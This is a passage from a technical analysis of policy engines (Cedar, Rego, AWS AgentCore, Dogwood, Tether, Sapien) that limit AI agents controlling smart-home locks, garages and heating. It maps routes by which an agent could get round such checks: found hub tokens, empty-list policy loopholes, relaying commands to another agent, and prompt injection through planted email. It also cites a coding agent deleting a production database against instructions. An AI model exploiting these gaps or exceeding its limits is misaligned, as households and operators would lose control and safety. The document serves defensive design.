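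Cedar denies by default and its forbid rules override its permit rules, whereas a Rego policy has to spell out both behaviors. Without the line that sets allow to false, the engine returns no result at 02:00, and the calling software has to treat the missing result as a denial. Without "not forbidden", the second rule would have no effect.

Rego and Cedar also handle missing facts differently. In Rego, `not` succeeds when the fact after it is missing. A rule that forbids opening the garage when `not input.context.is_home` therefore still blocks if `is_home` is missing, which is safer than the obvious Cedar version. But a rule that permits heating when `not input.context.quiet_hours` also permits it if `quiet_hours` is missing, whereas the corresponding Cedar permit would produce an error and be ignored. Whichever language a household uses, someone should test each rule with each of its facts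 removed.

Rego can express more than Cedar. It can loop through a list of devices, match text with regular expressions, fetch data from other services, and return a list of reasons along with the decision. Cedar has no loops. According to AWS's *Limitations*, it also has no regular expressions or ordinary fractional numbers, so a limit of 22.5 degrees requires a special decimal type.

These restrictions allow software to analyze Cedar policies as mathematical formulas. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a tool called Cedar Analysis that finds policies with impossible conditions, such as a refund rule for customers who are in both the gold and the platinum tier. A smart-home policy can contain a similar mistake when quiet hours span midnight. A forbid policy for those hours might require `context.local_hour >= 22 && context.local_hour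 < 6`, but no hour is both at least 22 and less than 6, so the policy never applies. Replacing `&&` with `||` ("or") corrects it.

Cedar Analysis can also compare two versions of a policy set and report which actions the new version permits in more cases. In AWS's example, adding a condition to an exception seems to make the policy stricter, but the new policy permits an order that the old one refused. The tool would probably not catch Windley's comparison with a group, because a request to open the group itself is logically possible. Open Policy Agent's standard tools rely mainly on tests that the policy's author writes, with sample requests and expected answers, so they catch the midnight mistake only if someone tests a late hour.

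| | Cedar | Open Policy Agent with Rego |
|---|---|---|
| No rule matches | Deny | No answer, unless the author sets a default |
| A permit and a forbid both match | Deny | Whatever the author wrote |
| Loops and regular expressions | No | Yes |
| Finding mistakes | Type checks and logical analysis of all possible requests | Type checks and tests on chosen requests |

Cedar seems the better fit for a few rules about doors and heating, since omitting a line cannot change its defaults. Rego makes more sense if the same program also has to interpret complicated tool calls.

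### Amazon's AgentCore Policy

AgentCore is an AWS service for running agents, and its Policy feature uses Cedar to check their tool calls. Policy became generally available on 3 March, as AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced. The agent calls tools over MCP through a gateway, which turns each call into a Cedar request and forwards the call only if the decision is Allow.

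The gateway also applies the policies when an agent requests the list of tools. It omits any tool that the policies would deny regardless of the arguments, so the tool never reaches the model. This resembles hiding an entity in Home Assistant, except that the gateway derives the list from the policies and nobody has to maintain it separately.

A company can start in LOG_ONLY mode, in which the engine records what it would have decided but does not block anything, according to AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration*. This is a good way to find out whether a new rule would disrupt normal work. Leaving the mode on by mistake would be risky on a gateway that leads to a lock, because the engine would not block an unlock command that the rules forbid.

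AWS built the product for companies, and its data model fits a home awkwardly. AWS's *Schema constraints* explains that each tool becomes an action and the resource is always the gateway. Policies cannot define custom entity types, so the front-door lock can appear only as text in the tool's arguments, such as "lock.front_door". A policy can compare that text, but it cannot use Cedar's groups to check whether the lock is a security device.

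A policy can also use only a limited set of facts, including the caller's identity, the tool's arguments and, as AWS's *Policy authoring guide* explains, the current time. The guide also describes Dogwood, an extension of Cedar for rules that depend on earlier actions in a session. None of this information shows whether an adult is at home. A developer could add an is_home argument to the tool, but the model would supply its value.

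AWS illustrates this distinction with a discount example in which the customer's tier comes from the login, where the model cannot alter it, and the order size comes from the model's tool call. A policy can still usefully check an argument against a limit, because the tool will act on that same argument. If the model requests 35 degrees, for example, the policy can deny the request. A claim about who is home is different, because including it in a tool call does not make it true.

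Like AWS, Stacklok puts Cedar in front of MCP tools. Its *Cedar policies* defines the principal as the client that makes the request. In a home, that would usually be the AI app, not the person speaking to it.

### Where to put the enforcement point

The same Cedar policies could run in the agent's software, at an MCP gateway or in the hub. They would make the same decisions in each place, but a command could reach the door unchecked by different routes depending on where the policies run.

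*Beyond Denial* (Windley, 2026) extends a working demonstration in which the policy check runs inside OpenClaw's own loop. Before OpenClaw runs a tool, it sends the proposed call to Cedar. If Cedar denies the call, the agent receives the denial and can make another plan. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has similar hooks that can block a tool call or give the model advice and have it try again.

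This kind of feedback helps when the agent responds by suggesting a permitted time for the heating. It can also prompt the agent to look for another way to reach its goal, which makes it more likely to find and use any gap in the rules.

A check inside one agent does not cover other agents. If the parents also connect ChatGPT to the hub, its calls do not pass through OpenClaw. Simple spoken commands that the hub's voice assistant handles without a model also bypass OpenClaw. An agent that can run programs and finds the hub's access token can bypass the check too, because the check receives only a request to run a program.

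At a gateway, one set of rules can cover several agents. AWS argues for putting the rules there because nobody should trust the model's plan to enforce its own limits, and it calls the gateway a checkpoint that the model can't circumvent. In the same article, AWS limits this claim to traffic that goes through the gateway. Home Assistant's own MCP endpoints and REST API keep working after a household installs a gateway somewhere else.

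ha-mcp, the community project that connects AI apps to the hub, adds yet another route. Its recommended version runs inside Home Assistant and asks for an administrator's access token during setup. People do combine these tools: Djelibeybi, in *Let OpenClaw control your home*, describes using ha-mcp to let OpenClaw control devices and answer through the house's voice assistants.

A gateway is hard to bypass if it holds the only credential. Zhou and Zhang describe systems in which an intermediary holds the passwords or tokens and the agent never receives them. An agent that finds the hub's REST address therefore cannot log in. Spoken commands that the hub handles itself still do not reach the gateway.

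A policy engine inside the hub can check every action at the point where it goes out to a device. This would cover actions from the voice assistant, outside AI apps, the REST API and ha-mcp's ordinary commands. None of Home Assistant's documented limits for models works this way, so a developer would have to add the engine.

That developer would have trouble distinguishing the agent from the adult. An outside app acts through the account of the person who connected it, so a command from the agent can look the same as a command from the adult's phone. A rule meant to block the agent would either fail to block it or also block the adult. Giving agents separate accounts would help. The hub would also have to recognize its own automations as a different principal, or the rule against unlocking might stop the automation that opens the front door when a smoke sensor goes off.

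| Enforcement point | What it checks | Routes that go round it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's software | Tool calls from that agent | Other agents, spoken commands that the hub handles itself, the hub's API if the agent can run programs and has a token |
| At an MCP gateway | Tool calls from every agent connected through it | The hub's own MCP addresses, its REST API, ha-mcp, spoken commands that the hub handles itself |
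| Inside the hub, where actions go out | Every action the hub carries out | The lock maker's own app, a second hub, a keypad or key, code in the hub that talks to the device directly |

The hub is the best place to protect a lock, because there are fewer ways to bypass it and most of those don't involve the agent. However, an agent with administrator tools might be able to change the hub's rules or turn off its policy engine, so the household would have to prevent it from doing either. A second check in the agent's software would still be useful because it gives the model feedback.

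### One tool that can do anything

The examples so far assume that the policy engine receives a specific action such as lock.unlock, but many agents have a more general tool. Home Assistant's administrator set lets a model perform any action, and ha-mcp's tools include ha_call_service and ha_bulk_control. If the enforcement point uses the tool's name as the Cedar action, turning off a reading lamp and unlocking the front door both become requests to use ha_call_service, so any permit or forbid applies to both. Hiding tools, as AgentCore does, doesn't help either, because it hides only those that the policies would always refuse.

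The enforcement point therefore has to read the arguments. Suppose an agent sends this call, in a house where the hallway contains the front-door lock and the lock on the cellar door:

```json
{
  "tool": "call_action",
  "arguments": {
    "action": "lock.unlock",
    "target": { "area_id": "hallway" }
  }
}
```

The real action is lock.unlock, which is simple to extract. The resource is harder to extract because the call does not name a lock. The enforcement point has to query the hub for the locks in the hallway and then send Cedar two requests, one for lock.front_door and one for lock.cellar. It should expand floors, labels and groups the same way. If Cedar denies either request, the safest response is to refuse the whole call and return the reason to the agent.

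After the check, the enforcement point should send the hub the two lock names instead of the word "hallway". Otherwise, someone could move a third lock into the hallway between the decision and the action, and the hub would open it without a check. Zhou and Zhang describe ZTAC, a system that handles this by identifying the target before it decides, then confirming at the moment of use that the operation reaches the same target.

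It is tempting to avoid this work by testing the arguments in the policy itself. For example, a household might want to let the agent unlock only the shed, and write a condition that every entity in the call must be on a list with one member:

```cedar
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"call_action",
  resource
)
when {
  context.input.action == "lock.unlock" &&
  ["lock.shed"].containsAll(context.input.entity_ids)
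};
```

If the agent names an area and sends an empty list of entities, the condition is true, because Cedar counts an empty list as contained in any other. The agent can then unlock the whole hallway under a rule about the shed. Requiring a non-empty list isn't enough, because the call could still name both lock.shed and the hallway. A policy that checks raw arguments has to rule out every other field that can select a device.

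The enforcement point also has to translate calls to narrower tools into the actions named in the policy. HassTurnOff, the general intent that also unlocks locks, can be called with just an area and a kind of device, as the instructions in the sudo.is copy of the source code recommended. The policy engine would then receive a request to turn something off in the hallway, and a rule forbidding lock.unlock would not match it unless the enforcement point translates turning off a lock into unlocking it.

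A few of the hub's actions conceal the result even from software that reads all the arguments:

- nuki.lock_n_go unlocks a Nuki lock, waits a few seconds and locks it again.
- matter.set_lock_credential adds a PIN to a lock, which lets someone open it later at the keypad.
- button.press presses a button entity, and only the household may know that the button opens the gate.
- conversation.process sends a sentence to a conversation agent, so an agent that cannot call lock.unlock could send "unlock the front door" to one that can.

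All four remain possible if a household blocks only lock.unlock, but a policy that permits only named actions on named devices blocks each of them until the household permits it.

Scripts have the same property, which can be useful. The name unlock_for_delivery does not identify the lock or show that the script will lock the door again. The household can permit that one script and forbid the agent to call lock.unlock itself. If the check runs in the agent's software or at a gateway, the engine receives only the call to the script, so the adults have to read the script before they permit it and prevent the agent from editing it. If the check runs inside the hub, the engine also receives the script's own call to lock.unlock. The hub must then identify the script as the principal for that call, or the rule that keeps the agent from unlocking the door will also block the script.

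## Turning household wishes into enforceable rules

A policy engine needs names, numbers and facts that are either true or false, but people at home say things like "no strangers after dark". A person or a program has to translate such wishes into rules.

### Translating "no strangers after dark"

The sentence doesn't even contain a verb. It could mean that the assistant must not unlock a door for a stranger, or that it must not speak to one through the doorbell either. Suppose the adults only mean unlocking. They still have several choices to make:

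| What the wish leaves open | Question | One possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Strangers" | Does a courier count, or a friend of the guest? | Anyone the adults are not expecting |
| "After dark" | Does it start at sunset or at a fixed hour, and when does it end? | From sunset to sunrise |
| The place | Only the front door, or every way in? | Every lock in a group called "entrances" |
| Exceptions | What about firefighters? | Allow unlocking while a smoke alarm is sounding |
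| Missing facts | What if the hub can't tell whether it is dark? | Refuse |

How a rule defines "dark" greatly affects whom it lets in. In London the sun sets before four in the afternoon in mid-December and after nine in the evening in late June, so a rule tied to sunset turns away a child's school friends in winter and admits a late salesman in summer. A fixed start time avoids this, but the rule also needs the right end time. *Say What You Mean* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a parent who wants to keep guests out after 10 PM but gets a rule that stops applying at midnight, so the lock lets a guest in at 2 AM.

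With the answers in the table, the rule looks like this in Cedar:

```cedar
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"assistant",
  action in [Action::"lock.unlock", Action::"lock.open"],
  resource in Group::"entrances"
)
unless {
  (context has sun_is_up && context.sun_is_up) ||
  (context has visitor_expected && context.visitor_expected) ||
  (context has smoke_alarm && context.smoke_alarm)
};
```

The unlock command names a door but not the person outside it, so this rule doesn't mention strangers and relies instead on a fact called visitor_expected, perhaps a switch that an adult turns on before a delivery. The switch shows that the household expects someone, but not that the person at the door is that visitor.

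The rule also shuts out the adults, because no exception applies when one of them comes home at nine on a winter evening and asks the assistant to unlock the door. The household would notice this fault within days, but it might never notice that anyone can walk in while the switch is on.

### Letting a language model write the rule

Cheng and colleagues built a system called LACE in which a language model does the translation. It works as follows:

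1. The homeowner describes a rule in ordinary language, and the model converts it into a policy with five fields: subject, resource, action, effect and conditions.
2. LACE turns the policy back into a sentence, and a language model judges whether it means the same as the original.
3. Z3, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, looks for conflicts between policies.
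4. LACE stores each policy with a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
5. When someone asks to use a device, LACE retrieves the policies whose vectors are closest to the request.
6. An ordinary rule engine decides simple requests. If the conditions are vague or complicated, a language model reads the retrieved policies and decides.
7. Open Policy Agent checks the model's decision. If the two disagree, LACE rejects the decision or asks the model again.

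The team tested the translation on 500 policies, 300 from an existing dataset and 200 written by language models. Four models each translated between 96% and 99% of them correctly, and all four reached 100% after LACE's checks.

That score is less reassuring than it looks, because a faithful translation can still be useless to a policy engine. In LACE's format, the household's wish could become this:

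```json
{
  "subject": ["strangers"],
  "resource": ["front door"],
  "action": ["unlock"],
  "effect": "denied",
  "conditions": ["after dark"]
}
```

All five fields are filled in, and the policy means the same as the original sentence, so it should pass the check on meaning. But it leaves all the questions in the table above unanswered. Some of LACE's own policies have this weakness. One lets guests operate smart plugs "within designated time slots approved by the homeowner" but doesn't list the slots. Another lets children change the volume of a speaker with "parental consent between 7 AM and 9 PM", which could mean either that they need consent only during those hours or that they may change the volume only then.

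The conflict check also flags some reasonable rules. LACE reports an inconsistency when two policies have the same effect but conditions that can never both be true. A policy that admits couriers from nine to twelve and another that admits them from two to five fit that definition, although nothing is wrong with them.

To test the decisions, the team labeled 1,000 requests by hand as "allow" or "deny". The best model, DeepSeek-V3, decided 88% correctly when it was given the matching policies and 86% when LACE had to find them first. The published precision and recall imply that about 100 of the roughly 140 errors were of one kind and 40 of the other. If the team counted "allow" as the positive answer, which seems likely, LACE wrongly allowed about 100 requests. The scores also imply that about 73% of the requests had the same correct answer, so three of the six models did worse than a program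 that always gives that answer. All six models are old, and current ones would probably do much better.

Open Policy Agent's final check covers only the policies that the search retrieved, and the best search methods found the right policy for 86% of requests. If the search misses the rule about strangers, neither the model nor the engine applies it. Cedar avoids this because it evaluates every policy. Open Policy Agent also can't determine whether the homeowner approved a time slot unless someone supplies that fact. If it has all the facts, it can decide without the model.

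LACE is therefore more convincing for writing rules than for applying them. A household could use a model to draft a policy, correct the draft, and leave each decision to an ordinary policy engine.

### Temporary access for visitors

*LLM-Driven Auto Configuration for Transient IoT Device Collaboration* (Shastri, Hanafy and colleagues, University of Massachusetts Amherst, 2025) describes a stricter format for the narrower job of giving visiting devices, such as a friend's phone or a delivery robot, temporary access to devices in the home. In its system, CollabIoT, the homeowner describes groups of devices and what each group may do, and a model fills in a fixed template.

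CollabIoT then checks whether the output fits the template, asks a language model whether the policy still means what the homeowner asked for, and looks for conflicts and for places or devices that don't exist in the home. It sends the first two kinds of error back to the model for repair and the third to the homeowner. For example, a request to open the "side door" in a house without one would lead the system to ask the homeowner about it.

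A visiting device that matches a policy receives a signed token for each home device it may use. The token lists the permitted functions, limits how often the visiting device can use them, and expires. A small program in front of each home device checks the token before passing on a command. Home Assistant's documentation for models does not describe this kind of narrow credential.

The team's main example resembles "Let the delivery person in". A small robot car arrives with a parcel and asks to use a computer-simulated garage camera and door lock. Shastri and colleagues describe the policy as letting the robot use the lock twice, once to unlock and once to lock. The policy they show permits unlocking twice per second and doesn't mention locking. The typed request already said "per sec", so the model did not cause this mistake, and comparing the rule with the request would not reveal it.

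CollabIoT would also have trouble with "after dark". The team writes that groups can depend on times and events, but their template has fields only for a device's location, type, status, manufacturer, owner and battery. The token's expiry limits how long access lasts rather than the time of day when it is allowed. Their sample token, for a virtual-reality headset, lasts about nine and a half hours, so a courier who received one like it at four in the afternoon could still use it at one in the morning.

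The test set had 40 policies, each written in a structured wording and a looser one. All five models handled the structured wording. With the looser wording, the smallest model, Gemma 3 12B, got 20% of the group definitions wrong, and CollabIoT's checks corrected all of these errors. Without worked examples in the prompt, the larger Gemma 3 27B got 70% of the loosely worded groups right, rising to 95% after repair.

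These results are good, but the test had only 20 examples of each kind of policy, and a perfect score on 20 is compatible with a true error rate above one in ten. In *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* by Wessner, Meuser and colleagues (2026), models translated requests about access to computer networks. The best were right up to 96.9% of the time in small networks, but some fell below 20% as the networks grew. Translation may likewise be harder for a house with a hundred devices than for a test bench with four.

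### How far to trust a check on the translation

LACE and CollabIoT both translate the finished rule back into ordinary language and compare it with the original. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, measured how well this works on 714 sentences from written access rules. Their system mistranslated 31 sentences, and the check caught 26 of them. The check sent 10.5% of all sentences to a person for review, which would be about two rules for a household with 20.

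Checks that look only at a rule's form do much worse. In an earlier system by the same team, these checks caught 9.2% of the errors in meaning that the researchers had planted.

Exporting a correctly translated rule to a policy engine can still change what the rule permits. Habib and colleagues export their rules to the Policy Machine, NIST's reference software for one access-control standard. Its language can't express conditions, so the export keeps them as comments, which have no effect on decisions. The rule "Couriers may enter before sunset" would then admit couriers at any hour. The team also tested a stricter export that omits every permission with a condition, so the engine denies the requests those permissions would have allowed.

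People also disagree about how to translate a wish into a rule. Two annotators who classified the same sentences sometimes disagreed about whether one was a permission, a prohibition or something else. Adults in the same house may well disagree about what "strangers" means, and may not find out until the rule blocks someone.

A household could better check a rule by looking at examples. Before the rule takes effect, the software could show the adults how the engine would answer a few requests, such as those from a courier at 17:00 in December, an adult without a key at 21:00, or a neighbor while the smoke alarm is sounding. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) describes a system that compiles and tests the Rego policies it generates. Such tests catch a misunderstanding only if the expected answers come from someone who knows what the household wants.

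### Learning the rules from past behavior

Software can also derive rules from the agent's normal behavior instead of the household's stated wishes. In *AgentGuardian*, Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) record an agent during a trial period in which they assume nothing goes wrong. Their software groups similar tool calls and turns each group into a rule, using patterns for text inputs and ranges for numbers. It also records the order in which the agent uses tools. After the trial, the software flags any call that falls outside the recorded inputs, hours or order, and can stop the agent.

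One learned rule lets a research agent read files only between 07:33:09 and 20:25:33. Those limits reflect when people happened to use the agent during the trial, and nobody chose them.

The team tested two office applications, a research assistant and an IT support agent. They learned the rules from 60 normal runs of each, then tested each on 40 more normal runs and 10 that broke the rules. AgentGuardian caught 18 of the 20 violations and wrongly rejected 8 of the 80 normal runs. Half of the wrongly rejected runs had unusually long inputs or processing times, and the rest departed from the recorded order of steps.

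Learned rules can also be hard to read. Abaev and colleagues describe one pattern as limiting the agent to text files in two folders. As printed, the pattern includes an alternative that matches any path without spaces, so it would let the agent read text files in other folders.

A home's routine changes more than an office's. If the example household recorded its assistant for two weeks in September, the software would block a request to turn on the heating at six on a January morning, because nobody needed heating at that hour in September. A new baby or a night shift would cause the same problem. The software would also block the assistant from opening the door during a fire unless the recording included a fire, and even then the team's option of discarding rare events could remove it.

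The opposite error is more dangerous. If the guest let friends in at midnight during those two weeks, midnight visits would become part of the permitted routine, even if the adults never approved of them.

AgentGuardian's rules can be updated from new recordings, but someone has to decide which new behavior is legitimate. A request to open the garage at three in the morning could come from a parent on a new shift or from a planted email. Rare actions also take a long time to learn. At one delivery a week, recording 60 deliveries would take more than a year. For a home, learned rules seem most useful as a first draft for the adults to correct, or as a reason to ask someone before an unusual action.

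### What share of written rules fixed checks can enforce

Once a rule is precise, ordinary code can usually enforce it. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University examined the safety and security requirements in three benchmarks, which cover airline customer service, an in-car assistant and medical records. They judged that fixed checks could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%). Nearly all of these needed only simple measures, such as checking a tool call's arguments before it runs or requiring a confirmation that the model can't skip.

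They then ran agents with and without the checks. In both cases, the agents' prompts contained the rules.

| Benchmark and model | Requirements that code can enforce | Tasks with a violation, without checks | Task success without checks | Task success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 42 of 51 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
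| Medical records, GPT-5 | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

When users deliberately tried to make the medical agent break a rule, it did so in 62% of tasks, and in 78% when it had more general tools. With the checks on, violations fell to zero everywhere. That result was guaranteed, because the same code that blocked forbidden calls also defined what counted as a violation, so even a badly written check would have scored zero.

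Task success rose in every comparison, although the airline gains were small enough to be due to chance. This result is more informative because the checks could have hindered the agent. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error messages from blocked calls helped.

The 74% covers only rules that someone had already tried to make precise, so it is not the share of a household's wishes that code can enforce. The researchers first reviewed 80 benchmarks and found that 85% stated no verifiable requirements. They took the airline and in-car rules from the few that did, and instructed a language model to write verifiable medical rules. A household wish such as "No strangers after dark" would still have to be made precise.

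None of the three benchmarks is set in a home. The closest is CAR-bench, in which an in-car assistant operates windows, lights and air conditioning for a person speaking to it. *Policy as Code* (2026) counts 58 tools and 19 policies in CAR-bench. One policy, which shows why cars are easier than homes, requires the assistant to close any window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning.

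*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) uses a model to turn this sentence into a rule with a trigger, a sensor reading, a threshold and a remedy. If the four windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, the rule requires the assistant to close the first two. The model had to infer little because the sentence contained the devices and the number.

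CAR-bench therefore suggests that fixed checks work well for device commands once the rules are precise. It can't show how well families write such rules. A carmaker knows every device in its cars and can write one policy for all its customers, whereas each household has different devices and different ideas about what guests may do.

Even in the car, the checks didn't prevent every failure. The system by Bouchekir and colleagues, running on Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in all three attempts on 7 of 10 tasks that tested whether it admitted what it couldn't do, but on only 4 of 10 tasks with ambiguous requests. Code can confirm that the assistant asked a question and got a yes, but not whether it should have asked.

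### Wishes that stay vague

Leaving a wish in the model's prompt takes much less work than turning it into an enforceable rule. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, because a prompt can guide the model but can't guarantee that it complies. In one incident Baracaldo cites, a coding agent deleted a company's production database despite clear instructions not to change anything. An access rule on the database could have blocked the deletion.

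Baracaldo classifies policies by how precise they are and how firmly a mechanism can enforce them, but does not conclude that every policy needs a fixed rule. A list of forbidden words is precise, so ordinary code should enforce it. "Prevent hateful speech" is vague and needs a trained model, which will sometimes be wrong. Between these cases are systems that split a complicated instruction into small steps and verify each one. The combination to avoid is a precise policy placed in a prompt when code could enforce it.

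A household rule such as "never open the garage between 22:00 and 06:00" belongs in a policy engine, but a wish such as "don't nag the children about the lights" can only be left to a model.

The argument for leaving more to models is that fixed rules handle everyday situations badly. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a child who may watch television at the weekend after finishing homework, unless there is an emergency. They also argue that a rule about "someone in the living room" should apply when the living-room camera reports motion, but that a rigid rule would not make this connection.

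The television example is less vague than it looks, because a parent can mark the homework as done and an engine can then check that fact along with the day and the smoke alarm. The camera example counts against the argument, because motion in a room does not mean that a person is there. In *Childproofing the Control Plane*, the owner's dog kept the bedroom lights off. A model that treats motion and a person's presence as equivalent would repeat that mistake.

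Other wishes are hard to turn into enforceable rules because no sensor reports whether a visitor "seems suspicious" or the house is "comfortable". Hong and colleagues found similar cases even among carefully written rules, such as an airline rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. They suggest replacing it with a cruder rule that blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce this rule, but it will refuse customers who ask in other words.

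Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake could do, which Baracaldo's two axes leave out. For a lock, it makes sense to replace "nobody suspicious" with "nobody we aren't expecting" and accept some wrong refusals. For lights, a model's guess is good enough. Heating can use both, with the engine keeping the temperature between 17 and 23 degrees and the model choosing a comfortable setting within that range.

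Emergencies are harder because the wish is vague and it is a serious mistake either to keep help out or to let an intruder in. If the guest falls on the stairs at night and asks the assistant to let the paramedics in, the rule about strangers keeps the door locked, because the smoke alarm is silent and no adult has turned on the switch for expected visitors. The adults could add an exception for whenever someone reports an emergency, but a burglar at the window could falsely report one, and so could an attacker using a planted email.

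Hospitals face a similar conflict. Baracaldo describes their "break-the-glass" rules, which let an emergency doctor open the records of another doctor's patient. A hospital can check that the person asking is a doctor on its staff, but the home assistant has only a voice from the stairs to identify the speaker.

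## Sequences of actions, saved automations and undoing mistakes

Even a precise rule can fail if it covers only one action at a time. Suppose the adults let the assistant turn off the motion alert, because the dog keeps setting it off, and open the garage, because they often come home with their hands full. If the assistant follows instructions planted in an email, it could turn off the alert and then open the garage without the family being warned. Cedar would permit both calls because it decides each request without regard to earlier ones.

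### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Dogwood, AWS's extension of Cedar, adds a second kind of condition, `when temporal`, which the engine checks against a log of the agent's calls and their outcomes. In Home Assistant, the motion alert would usually be an automation, and the action automation.turn_off disables it. With simplified action names, the rule could look like this:

```cedar
forbid (
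  principal,
  action == Action::"cover.open_cover",
  resource
)
when { context.input.entity_id == "cover.garage_door" }
when temporal {
  !Action::"automation.turn_on"::response{
    input.entity_id: "automation.motion_alert"
  }
  since within 24h
  Action::"automation.turn_off"::request{
    input.entity_id: "automation.motion_alert"
  }
};
```

The rule blocks the garage if the agent has asked to turn off the alert in the last 24 hours and has not turned it back on since.

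The log records a request when the agent makes a call, but a response only when the action finishes, so a rule's decision can depend on which one it counts. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives AWS's example of three $2,000 transfers that arrive together under a $5,000 limit. A rule that adds up responses permits all three because none has finished, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third. An agent could also send both home commands at once, so the garage rule treats the alert as off as soon as the agent requests it, but as on again only after the response.

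The rule still has gaps. If the agent opens the garage and then turns off the alert, the result is the same but the rule does not apply, so the household needs another rule for that order. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the log covers only one session, which the calling app identifies, and conditions can look back at most 24 hours. The rule therefore does not stop an agent that turns off the alert in one session and opens the garage in the next. Adding or changing a temporal rule also ends open sessions, and the new ones start with an empty log.

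For this particular danger, a rule without memory works better, because the hub knows whether the alert is on:

```cedar
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"cover.open_cover",
  resource in Group::"garage_doors"
)
unless { context has motion_alert_on && context.motion_alert_on };
```

This rule applies in every session, even when an adult turned off the alert in the hub's own app. The drawback is that it stops an adult who turned off the alert for a party from opening the garage. A log is useful for rules that depend on who took an earlier step, or on a step that doesn't change any device's state. Examples of such rules are a limit on how often the agent may open the garage and a ban on unlocking doors after the agent has read an email.

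Keeping a log has drawbacks. According to InfoQ, Cedar's analysis tools do not work on temporal conditions, and evaluation can slow down as the log grows. AWS offers the open-source interpreter for experiments and advises against using it to authorize real actions. In a home, the log would also be a detailed record of when the family comes and goes.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, take the opposite approach and list the sequences that an agent may follow. A model writes a new policy for each task, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so a planted email cannot influence it. For the delivery, the policy might be:

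```text
view_doorbell* . unlock(entity="lock.front_door") . lock(entity="lock.front_door")
```

The star means "any number of times" and the dots mean "then". Turning off the alert is not in the sequence, so the engine refuses it. Tiffany and colleagues analyzed whether an attacker in full control of the agent could still complete an attack without violating each policy. The policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks in AgentDojo, a set of tests for prompt injection, and 62% to 85% in Toolathlon, which has longer tasks. The agents completed nearly as many tasks as without the policies.

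Sapien can't make an agent finish a sequence. The agent may unlock the door and then stop, leaving it unlocked without breaking the policy. Dogwood has the same limit, although AWS plans to add rules about what must eventually happen. For now, a timer in the hub is a safer way to relock the door after the courier leaves.

### Labels that follow information

Some sequences are dangerous because of where information ends up. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into it, and uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but only the second leaks the inventory.

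Tether is a policy engine for agents that run commands on a computer. It keeps a label for each file and network address, a label for what the agent has read so far, and a note of whether the agent has administrator rights. One scale of labels runs from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and another separates trusted from untrusted material. On a single scale, with L(x) for the label of a file and T for the agent's own label, the main updates are as follows (leaving out the labels of folders):

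| Action | Update |
|---|---|
| The agent reads x | T becomes max(T, L(x)) |
| The agent copies x to y without reading it | L(y) becomes L(x) |
| The agent writes to y | L(y) becomes max(L(y), T) |

A rule names an action, a condition on the labels, and a result. If the household labeled its motion-sensor history Sensitive, this rule would keep it at home:

```text
rule keep_history_home :
  on uploadNet(src, dest)
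  if σ[src, content] ⊑ Internal ∨ dest ∈ HomeNetwork
  then allow else deny "household history"
```

Here σ looks up a label, ⊑ means "no more sensitive than", and ∨ means "or". One rule is enough however many times the agent copies the history first. With Dogwood, someone would have to write a pattern for each possible chain of copies. Sistla and colleagues calculate that covering up to k copies, with m ways to copy a file, takes m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns. For three ways to copy and up to three copies, that is 39 patterns.

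Tether runs a command on a temporary copy of the file system to find out what it does, recording its effects and holding back its network requests. It then keeps or discards the changes, depending on the policy. This part of the design wouldn't work in a smart home, because a garage door can't be opened on a trial basis. It is also less necessary there, since the name of a call such as lock.unlock already describes its effect.

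The researchers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the policy engine. They proved that, as with Cedar, a denial overrides any permission and the order of the rules doesn't matter. They also proved that no rule can bypass a required policy, that a denied action leaves the labels unchanged, and that their 24-rule policy provides seven guarantees, such as that Secret data never reaches an agent that starts without any. The proofs hold for sequences of any length but assume that Tether correctly identifies what each command does. In separate tests of that step, an attacking agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts against an early version and in none against the third.

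On recorded runs of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks whose steps it could model and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews commands, caught 91.6% of the attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. When it also received Tether's policy, those figures fell to 89.2% and 3.5%.

The perfect score doesn't cover attacks that use databases or background processes, or attacks that can be recognized only by reading the content, such as malicious code in a file the agent is allowed to edit. The team also refined the policy using benchmark runs, which probably helped its score. They don't report how much delay Tether adds, only that tracing commands slowed their experiments. Delay matters in a smart home because people who control lights by voice don't want to wait.

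Seventeen of the false alarms came from agents that had opened sensitive files, for instance during a broad search. A home agent could have the same problem if it requests the state of every device when the user only asked about the lights. It would pick up the indoor camera's label, and later harmless actions might fail. Tools that read one room at a time would make this less likely.

### IoTGuard and automations that trigger each other

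Researchers studied unsafe combinations of actions in smart homes before language models controlled devices. In 2019, *IOTGUARD*, by Celik, Tan and McDaniel, described a system for automation apps on SmartThings, Samsung's smart-home platform, and IFTTT, a service that links devices and websites through if-then rules.

In one example, an app switches the lights on and off while the owners are away so that the house looks occupied. A second app treats a light turning on as a sign that someone is home and puts the house in home mode. A third app then turns on the heater and unlocks the patio door. Each app works as its developer intended, but together they unlock the door while the owners are away.

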